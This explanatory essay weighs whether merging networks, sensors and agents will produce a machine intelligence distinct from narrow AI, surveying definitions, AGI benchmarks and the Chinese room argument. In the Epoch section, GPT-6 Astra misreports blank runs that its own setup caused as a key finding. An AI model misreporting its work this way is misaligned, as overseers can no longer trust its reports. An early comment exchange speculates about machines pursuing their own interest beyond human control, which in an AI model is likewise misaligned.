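# Whether merging technologies will soon produce a machine intelligence distinct from narrow AI

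## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do tasks that require cognition when people do them, such as reasoning, learning and understanding language. Most people who use the phrase mean artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers use it instead for a "true" machine intelligence distinct from today's AI, which they consider narrow. They say it will soon arise as networks, sensors, robots and computing merge.

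Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading medical scans. A chess program that can beat every human player still cannot read a scan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people do, though writers set different thresholds for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on which more than 100 independent experts advised, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The leading systems of December 2026 belong to this category, which lies between narrow AI and AGI. Since these systems are no longer narrow, anyone who contrasts them with a true machine intelligence has to say what they lack.

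### Three questions in one claim

The strongest version of the claim is as follows. A general-purpose model learns mostly from recorded data, in a data center, before its release, and has no steady contact with the physical world. If engineers connected such models to billions of sensors and machines, and let them act and observe the results continuously, the combined system would have an understanding of the world that none of its parts has and that more training on recorded data would not provide. Such a system should arrive soon because every component is already on sale.

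That argument raises three questions. Could a machine have a different kind of intelligence, rather than just more or less of the same kind? Would merging technologies produce it? Would that happen soon? The claim is true only if the answer to all three is yes, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of those answers.

The answer to one of these questions can also be yes while the answer to another is no. Linking devices might make AI far more useful without creating a new kind of mind, or a new kind of mind might appear inside a single model in a data center, without help from sensors or robots. A forecast that AGI is three years away supports the merging idea only if the forecaster expects merging to produce AGI.

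### "Machine nervous systems require machine minds"

The claim about merging technologies usually starts from the Internet of Things (IoT), which means physical objects with sensors or controls that exchange data over a network. A November 2014 post in Cisco's *Internet of Everything (IOE)* series gives the examples of alarm clocks, cars, coffee makers, fridges, baby monitors and smart watches. "Internet of Everything" is a broader term from Cisco, a networking company, that also includes people and processes.

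Christoforos Anagnostopoulos set out the idea in *Internet of Everything and Machine Intelligence*, a guest post on Cisco's blog, dated March 30, 2015 in Cisco's index of posts. He began with the fridge that orders its own milk, which he thought a small-minded use of the technology because the value lies in the network, not in any single connection. He wrote that homes, hospitals, schools and factories were each growing a small nervous system of sensors and processors, and that these systems were still separate but would soon join into one network of the physical and industrial world. He argued that the purpose of such a network is to understand, predict and control as well as to sense, and that no human can do that with so much data. He concluded, "Machine nervous systems require machine minds."

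He then said that we can now build those minds, citing recent successes in computer vision, translation and medical diagnosis. In his account, engineers build the mind separately, by machine learning, and connect it to the network, so the mind does not arise from the network itself. The network supplies the data and the reason to want a mind. The mind he described is also not distinct from narrow AI, since vision, translation and diagnosis were standard examples of narrow AI in 2015. He expected practical benefits, such as factories that foresee breakdowns and hospitals that get early warning of life-threatening conditions. He also had a commercial interest in the idea. According to Cisco's page about him, *Christoforos Anagnostopoulos*, he had co-founded Mentat Innovations, a start-up that applied machine learning to "data in motion", and Cisco had chosen it for its entrepreneurs' program.

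In a comment below the post, a reader made a much bolder claim that is not in the post itself. The reader thought it inevitable that a new and predominant "cognitive entity" would emerge from the internet by self-assembly. The reader compared about 2 billion internet users with 13 billion neurons in the brain, which would put the internet only one order of magnitude short, but admitted that this was a simplification. The comparison equates people with cells and leaves out what the connected parts would have to do for the whole to think. Anagnostopoulos partly agreed. He replied that machines might develop "minds of their own" in the sense of pursuing their own interest beyond human control, though perhaps without being sentient.

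Cisco has a newer version of the merging idea that connects AI agents, which are models that work toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools and reading the results. The Next Platform's *With Cisco Outshift, Agentic AI Is Teed Up* describes a plan for an "Internet of Cognition" from Outshift, Cisco's incubator. Outshift's Pandey grants that agents can already pass messages and take on roles, but thinks they need a way to think together "so they operate as a single entity". The hoped-for result is "distributed superintelligence". In 2015 the connected parts were thermostats and factory sensors, and someone had to add the intelligence from outside. An agent in 2026 already has general abilities before anyone connects it to another, so it is harder to tell what the connection adds.

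### What "machine intelligence" has meant

The term "machine intelligence" has never had a settled meaning, though one would expect it to if true machine intelligence were an established category. TechRadar's *The $13,500 that changed the fate of humanity* traces the first known use of "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. In Britain, "machine intelligence" was popular for a while. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* records a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception from 1966, a Department of Machine Intelligence from 1970 and a Department of Artificial Intelligence from 1974.

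*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs a 1972 meeting on Lake Como at which ten men from AI and neighboring industries discussed the social effects of their work. They used "machine intelligence" and "AI" interchangeably to mean machines with intelligence comparable to a human's. So "AI" once also had the ambitious meaning that some writers now reserve for "true" machine intelligence. The Library of Congress still lists "Machine intelligence" as a variant of "Artificial intelligence", as does the US National Library of Medicine in NCBI's *Artificial Intelligence* entry.

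The phrase "machine intelligence" became popular again among investors. Shivon Zilis, then at the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, used it as the heading for a chart of the industry that she drew from a list of 2,529 start-ups. *The current state of machine intelligence 2.0* (Zilis, 2015) dates that first chart to exactly a year earlier, December 10, 2014. Her original text, which she reprints on her website below O'Reilly's *The Current State of Machine Intelligence 3.0*, defines the phrase as a unifying term for what others call machine learning and artificial intelligence. She would have preferred not to use a new label, but when she wrote "artificial intelligence", too many people got distracted by whether certain companies were "true AI". The merging claim uses the phrase to raise the question she was trying to avoid.

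Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky of Numenta, a company that builds software modeled on the brain, took the opposite approach. In *What is Machine Intelligence vs. Machine Learning vs. Deep Learning* (2016), they complained that the field had no agreed vocabulary and that "artificial intelligence" had become almost meaningless. They reserved "machine intelligence" for systems that learn as they believed the brain does. This definition does try to identify a difference in kind, and it can be judged only along with their theory of the brain. It also placed Numenta's own product, but not those of its competitors, on the path to true intelligence.

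Later in 2016, Enders, King and colleagues at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, gave another definition in *Understanding AI, ML, and Machine Intelligence*. They wrote that a technology has machine intelligence if it can take actions that maximize its chance of achieving its goals in its environment. A chess program does that, so this definition does not exclude narrow AI.

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gives two accounts of machine intelligence. Its guide *Machine Intelligence* says the term "overlaps substantially with artificial intelligence" and tends to stress the integration of abilities in a whole system. A second IEEE page, *Machine intelligence*, ties the term to perception and action in a feedback loop, and contrasts it with AI that only produces text or images. This second account comes closest to what the merging claim needs, since it makes sensors and machinery part of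 the definition. But the page's examples include quality inspection on a production line. A camera that spots faulty parts and an arm that removes them would qualify, yet together they are as narrow as a chess program, because acting on the physical world doesn't determine how many kinds of task a system can do.

A writer who predicts "true" machine intelligence has to supply a criterion for it, because the label doesn't include one, and different criteria will give different answers about the same system.

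### How today's systems work

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. IEEE explains that in a network for images, early layers pick out features such as edges, and later layers combine these into whole objects. The network learns these features through training, without anyone writing them in by hand. A program feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, calculates which way to move each adjustable number to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats this a great many times.

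A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text, and often images and sound, and is then trained further to carry out tasks. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones so far. Its error is measured by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and lower is better.

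Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to over 45%. While making this seemingly modest gain on a single task, the models went from fluent conversation to useful step-by-step reasoning, and then to what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He writes that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss. The training task is narrow in form, but people have written about almost everything, and predicting all of it well takes many skills. A system's training task is therefore a poor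 guide to whether the system is narrow.

Further training draws out and adds to these abilities. In reinforcement learning, one such method, the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in December 2026 that show how much it can matter. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction loss, but Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140.

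Developers turn a model into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model receives a goal, such as repairing a faulty program, and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the job is done or the budget runs out.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A standard laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, IT之家 reports, citing Kaplan's post. Companies finish such a run in months by using many chips at once. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, Transformer notes.

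### Where general ability has come from so far

By December 2026 a single model can do work that once required separate systems and experts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted twin Mythos 5 in June, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the same model could find security flaws of the kind that states exploit, design new drug candidates, and play a Game Boy game using only screenshots. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's lead over its predecessors grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2. At OpenAI, a model upgrade led to a series of answers to long-standing mathematical questions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The models also help to build their successors.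 Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited much of the speedup to AI itself. These abilities came mainly from training single models in data centers. Pachocki's simplified recipe in OpenAI's essay is to build a large computer, train one model on a lot of data, and then draw out what it can do.

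Merging technologies played some part in this. Much of the training text came from the web, where people's writing had accumulated, and a data center is thousands of chips joined by very fast links. But engineers used these connected systems to train a model, and the general ability lies in the model.

Those who expect more from merging see several possible routes. The first is connection alone, where intelligence appears without anyone having designed it once enough computers and devices are linked. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this possibility in 1993. The second is to give a model sensors and a body, on the theory that a stream of sights, forces and the consequences of its actions would teach it things about the physical world that text cannot. The third is pooled computation, which would use processors in many places, connected by ordinary internet links, to train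 one model that no single data center has to hold. The fourth is a team of models that divide the work and read one another's messages. The team would have general ability even if no member had it. The fifth is new hardware, which covers chips that imitate neurons, living neurons grown on electrodes, and implants that join a brain to a computer.

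## Telling machine intelligence from narrow AI by performance

A general intelligence might differ from a narrow one in how many kinds of task it can do and how quickly it learns a new one. An observer can test both without a theory of how the system works or a view on whether it understands anything or is conscious. The leading models have improved so much on both since 2025 that judgments made then are out of date.

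### Passing for human

The oldest outside test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the game with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without that instruction, the rate was 36%. For ELIZA, a 1960s chat program with a small set of stock replies, it was 23%.

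Instructions on how to act doubled the same model's score without adding to its knowledge, so the game measures acting at least as much as ability. A program built only for small talk could pass and still be narrow, while a very capable model that freely admits to being a machine would fail. A test that separates narrow from general AI has to specify which tasks count and how much.

### A sum over every possible environment

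The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general answer. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent under test. The environment μ sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. It can be anything a computer program could simulate, such as a card game or a model of a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

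Suppose there are only three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from simplest to most complex. A specialist that plays the simplest one perfectly and scores nothing in the others gets a total of 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets slightly more, 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525. If the specialist's one skill were in the most complex environment, its total would be only 0.125. But if the generalist scored 0.55 everywhere, its total would be about 0.48, less than the 0.5 of the specialist in the simplest environment, so the formula can rank a specialist above a generalist even though it rewards breadth.

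This definition also sets no boundary between narrow and general intelligence. A chess program, a language model and a person would all get a score on the same scale, so "true" machine intelligence could only score higher than narrow AI, not differ from it in kind.

The formula is impractical as a test because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by generating random programs, using them as environments and averaging an agent's results. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, which supplies the formula's weighting.

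The weights also depend on the programming language. An environment that takes one bit to describe in one language might take three in another. In the toy case, swapping the weights of the simplest and most complex environments would cut the specialist's total from 0.5 to 0.125, even though the specialist would not change.

The preference for simplicity has critics too. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in decisions but rejects this justification. The objection matters because people want a general intelligence to do complex things, such as run a hospital. Adding 100 bits to an environment's description cuts its weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, so success in running a hospital would hardly affect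 the total score.

### Breadth measured ability by ability

A more practical approach starts from human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many mental tests and seeing which results rise and fall together, and it adapts the human tests for machines. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

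| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

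Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". GPT-5 scored full marks in two abilities and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. On their summary page, Hendrycks and colleagues single out that zero as a critical deficit.

GPT-5 is well over a year old, and its score for on-the-spot reasoning is a poor guide to newer models, which solve unfamiliar puzzles far better. Its mathematics score can't go up because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proves a famous conjecture earns the same 10% as GPT-5 did. This limit makes sense for a measure of breadth, but it means that newer models can gain points only in the areas where they are weak.

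The main dispute is over how to average the scores. A model with full marks in nine abilities and no lasting memory would get 90%, which sounds like near-human intelligence, but a person who could not form new memories would struggle in almost any job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strength in one ability should not make up for failure in another. It replaces the ordinary average with a range of averages, some of which penalize low scores heavily. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the result to zero. Across the whole range, GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 57% on the ordinary average. Neither number is the correct one, because the ordinary average measures how much a system can do, while the lower figure measures how far anyone can rely on it to do all of it.

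*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a method for judging claims that AGI has arrived, raises another difficulty. It describes this definition's standard of comparison, the well-educated adult, as precise, but finds it unclear whether success on request is enough. A model might do well on every subtest when given the question, yet fail to notice during a long job that it needs the skill being tested.

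In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems separately on performance and generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging and general.

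This scheme helps because it separates generality from performance, which everyday talk of "narrow AI" mixes up. A system can be general but mediocre, or narrow but unbeatable. The scheme's weakness is that it rates a general system by its performance on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, but leaves the list of tasks to later work.

The second approach makes a start on that list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. The framework describes what a system can do in relation to human abilities, faculty by faculty. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced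 it in March and launched a public competition to build the tests. The framework gives more room than the list by Hendrycks and colleagues to learning, self-monitoring and dealing with other people, which matter in work that takes longer than answering a question.

### Speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence rises with the difficulty of the new situations it can handle and falls with the amount of built-in knowledge and experience it needed to handle them. If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other ten million, the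 first is more intelligent by this definition.

The ARC-AGI series tries to measure this with unfamiliar problems. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, such as every object falling or everything vanishing except the largest shape. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Because the rule differs from task to task, memorizing old answers helps little.

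*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% on the first version of the test until 2024. Scores stayed low for longer on the second version, whose rules combine several steps, and the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. Both versions are now nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

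The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaced grids with small turn-based computer games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what each action does by trying it, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games use no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as objects and counting. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

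The scoring follows Chollet's definition by counting actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%, so an AI that tries everything until something works scores close to zero. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

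In April, Chollet said that rapid gains on this test would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Such gains followed within months, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scoring 99.9% in early September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra played by writing itself compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs as it played. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, added rules for combat, then modeled how the guards moved, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Astra was learning in the ordinary sense, because it formed a theory of the game,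 tested it and corrected it.

Astra also learned these games faster than a typical person. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline was the median of the people who completed each level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles. Beating it is a weaker result than beating the best players. According to The Decoder, the scoring at launch used a tougher standard, the second-best of ten first-time players.

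The scores depend heavily on how the model keeps track of its work. ARC Prize uses two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results under the standard setup, and the leaderboard gives the higher figures.

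| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, which also treats all companies alike. The adapter is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. The adapter also contains no help with any particular game. Earlier in the year, by contrast, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 tools built by hand for one game, and it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on one it did not know, The Decoder reports. Those scores show narrow ability, whereas in the autumn results the same general setup works across the whole set of games.

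One better reason to doubt that ARC-AGI separates general from narrow intelligence is that a specialized model can do well on it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which the company's researchers designed around the grid format and trained only on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model can't hold a conversation or write a program, yet it solved about 76% of the public test tasks in the first version. It scored only about 17% on the second version, so harder puzzles do reveal its narrowness, but a high score alone doesn't establish generality.

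Another concerns the experience that the test leaves out. Chollet's definition counts all the experience a system has had, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken within a game. A language model has already trained on a large share of what people have written, and possibly on many similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, warned that models can overfit to a type of test when their training covers it well, even if they have never seen the particular questions. People also start with years of experience and whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to measure that and a model's training on one scale. The result establishes that a trained model can now learn some unfamiliar tasks with fewer attempts than a typical person, but not that the whole process, training included, is as efficient as human learning.

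ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It announced at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The series exists to find tasks that are still easy for people and hard for AI, so each version is bound to become outdated, even if critics could accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas. By Chollet's standard, an AGI can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One set of games can show that a system doesn't meet that standard but can't confirm that it does.

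### Famous proofs and ordinary office work

The same models now do things no human had managed but fall short on tasks that employees do every week. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees in both proofs the abilities its games test, which are setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model had already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems.

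Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In the latest round, published in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the standard on any of the tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

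Some failures from the October round show what was missing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while a staff designer drew a clean, simple one.

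A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis probably makes such mistakes because success is harder to define for some tasks than for others. A proof has an exact goal and a definite test of success, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, and developers can train it on similar problems with automatic grading. But nobody can write down in advance exactly what makes a chart clear or a finding important. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. Reviewers have noticed the same pattern in daily use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

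Epoch's test is small, however. The October round had 11 tasks, all from one organization, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are ones that models can't yet do well, so the scores understate how much models can do.

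The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI's result on a real freelance project with that of the professional who did the job. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That rate is still low, though newer models have since come out. It shows that AI can't yet replace a whole market of specialists, but that is a much higher standard than the general ability of one person, since few people could design a building, animate a film and build a web app to a paying client's satisfaction.

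### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether a system can find the idea that makes a new theory possible, which is different from solving a problem that someone else has stated. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

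A 1911 cutoff is well chosen because most of the ingredients of general relativity were in print by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had already argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Nobody had yet combined these into a theory in which matter curves space and time. The cutoff also keeps the answer out of the training data. Today's text contains it many times over, so the ability of a model trained on that text to explain general relativity is no evidence that it could have discovered the theory.

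Running the test properly would be hard. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Modern introductions to old books and wrongly dated scans could add later material to the training data. The people asking the questions would know the answer and could reveal it, since even a request for a geometric theory of gravity gives away much of the discovery. A fair version would give the model the physics of the day and its known puzzles and let it decide what to pursue.

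Passing Hassabis's test would be strong evidence of originality, but failing it would be little evidence that a system is narrow, because nearly every human would fail too. The test therefore sets a standard of genius, well above the educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use. People wanted such a test partly because of the suspicion that models only recombine answers they have read. That reason no longer holds, since no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026. But people had posed that problem long before, so it is still an open question whether a model can decide for itself that a new concept is needed, and then find it.

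### Whether "narrow" still fits

The leading models of December 2026 are not narrow in the sense of being limited to one kind of task. A single model can prove theorems, learn unfamiliar games, write software and draft research articles, though some of the articles need editing. Calling these models narrow would require redefining the word to mean "worse than people at something important", which would also describe nearly every person.

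Writers disagree about whether these models are AGI, more because they set different thresholds than because they disagree about what the models can do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the threshold at an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. Semafor noted in the spring that the physicist who invented the term and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had both already said that AGI was here. ARC Prize uses a stricter definition and disagrees.

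None of the performance tests shows a gap between narrow AI and a separate kind of intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, with July's results in between. Someone who believes in "true" machine intelligence could reply that no test has yet shown the real difference, but would still have to explain what that difference is.

The most promising candidate is lasting learning. When training ends, the developer fixes the model's adjustable numbers, and using the model doesn't change them. Whatever it learns during a job stays in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Notes are a partial substitute. GPT-6 Astra can keep them in OpenAI's coding tool and search them after its context window has filled up. Notes preserve facts and simple rules well, but much of what a person learns from a year in a job is hard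 to write down. The ARC-AGI-3 results give a rough idea of how much is lost. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points lower when it relies on its own notes than when software also preserves its reasoning, and this loss occurs within a single game. Developers can also train the next model on records of how people used the last one, but then the learning happens between releases and the company controls it.

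Lasting learning would not be enough to make a system general. A spam filter that adjusts whenever a user marks a message learns for as long as it runs, but it remains as narrow as a chess program. For a system that is already broad, though, lasting learning would remove the deficit that the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues exposed most clearly. The merging claim also assumes this ability. Connecting a model to billions of sensors gives it far more to observe, but its understanding of the world won't grow with the stream of data unless it can retain what it learns.

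## Telling them apart by inner workings

Some writers think intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers, so they would deny that a system is intelligent even if it passed every performance test. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and produces each line by looking it up. It would pass Turing's test, yet few people would call it intelligent.

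Nobody could build such a machine, because 27 characters can form about 10¹⁴³¹ different texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the example shows why it is reasonable to look inside a system as well as at its answers. Critics of today's AI have proposed that a truly intelligent system must understand what it says, work like a brain, have goals of its own, or solve many problems with a few ideas.

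### Understanding and the Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known argument about understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man compares the shapes of the characters with the rules, copies out whatever characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. Searle reasoned as follows:

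1. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, which is to handle symbols according to their shape.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not, just as a brain can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer assumes the man would know if something in his head understood Chinese, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

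The robot reply is closer to the merging claim. Its supporters agree with Searle that the symbols in the room mean nothing, but they think this is because the room has no contact with the world. They argue that if the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its word for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, which he could process without knowing where they came from. If Searle is right, adding sensors to a program will not give it understanding, however many are added.

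Searle thought that some machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and held that anything with the same causal powers would understand too. But he never specified which powers those are, so nobody can check whether a given computer has them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper on legal status for AI, gives the usual functionalist answer that if organization matters and biological material does not, nobody should dismiss a sufficiently sophisticated system just because it is artificial. Searle rejects that premise, so the answer does not resolve the disagreement.

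Researchers can now partly examine how a language model produces its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated candidate words for the second rhyme before it began the second line.

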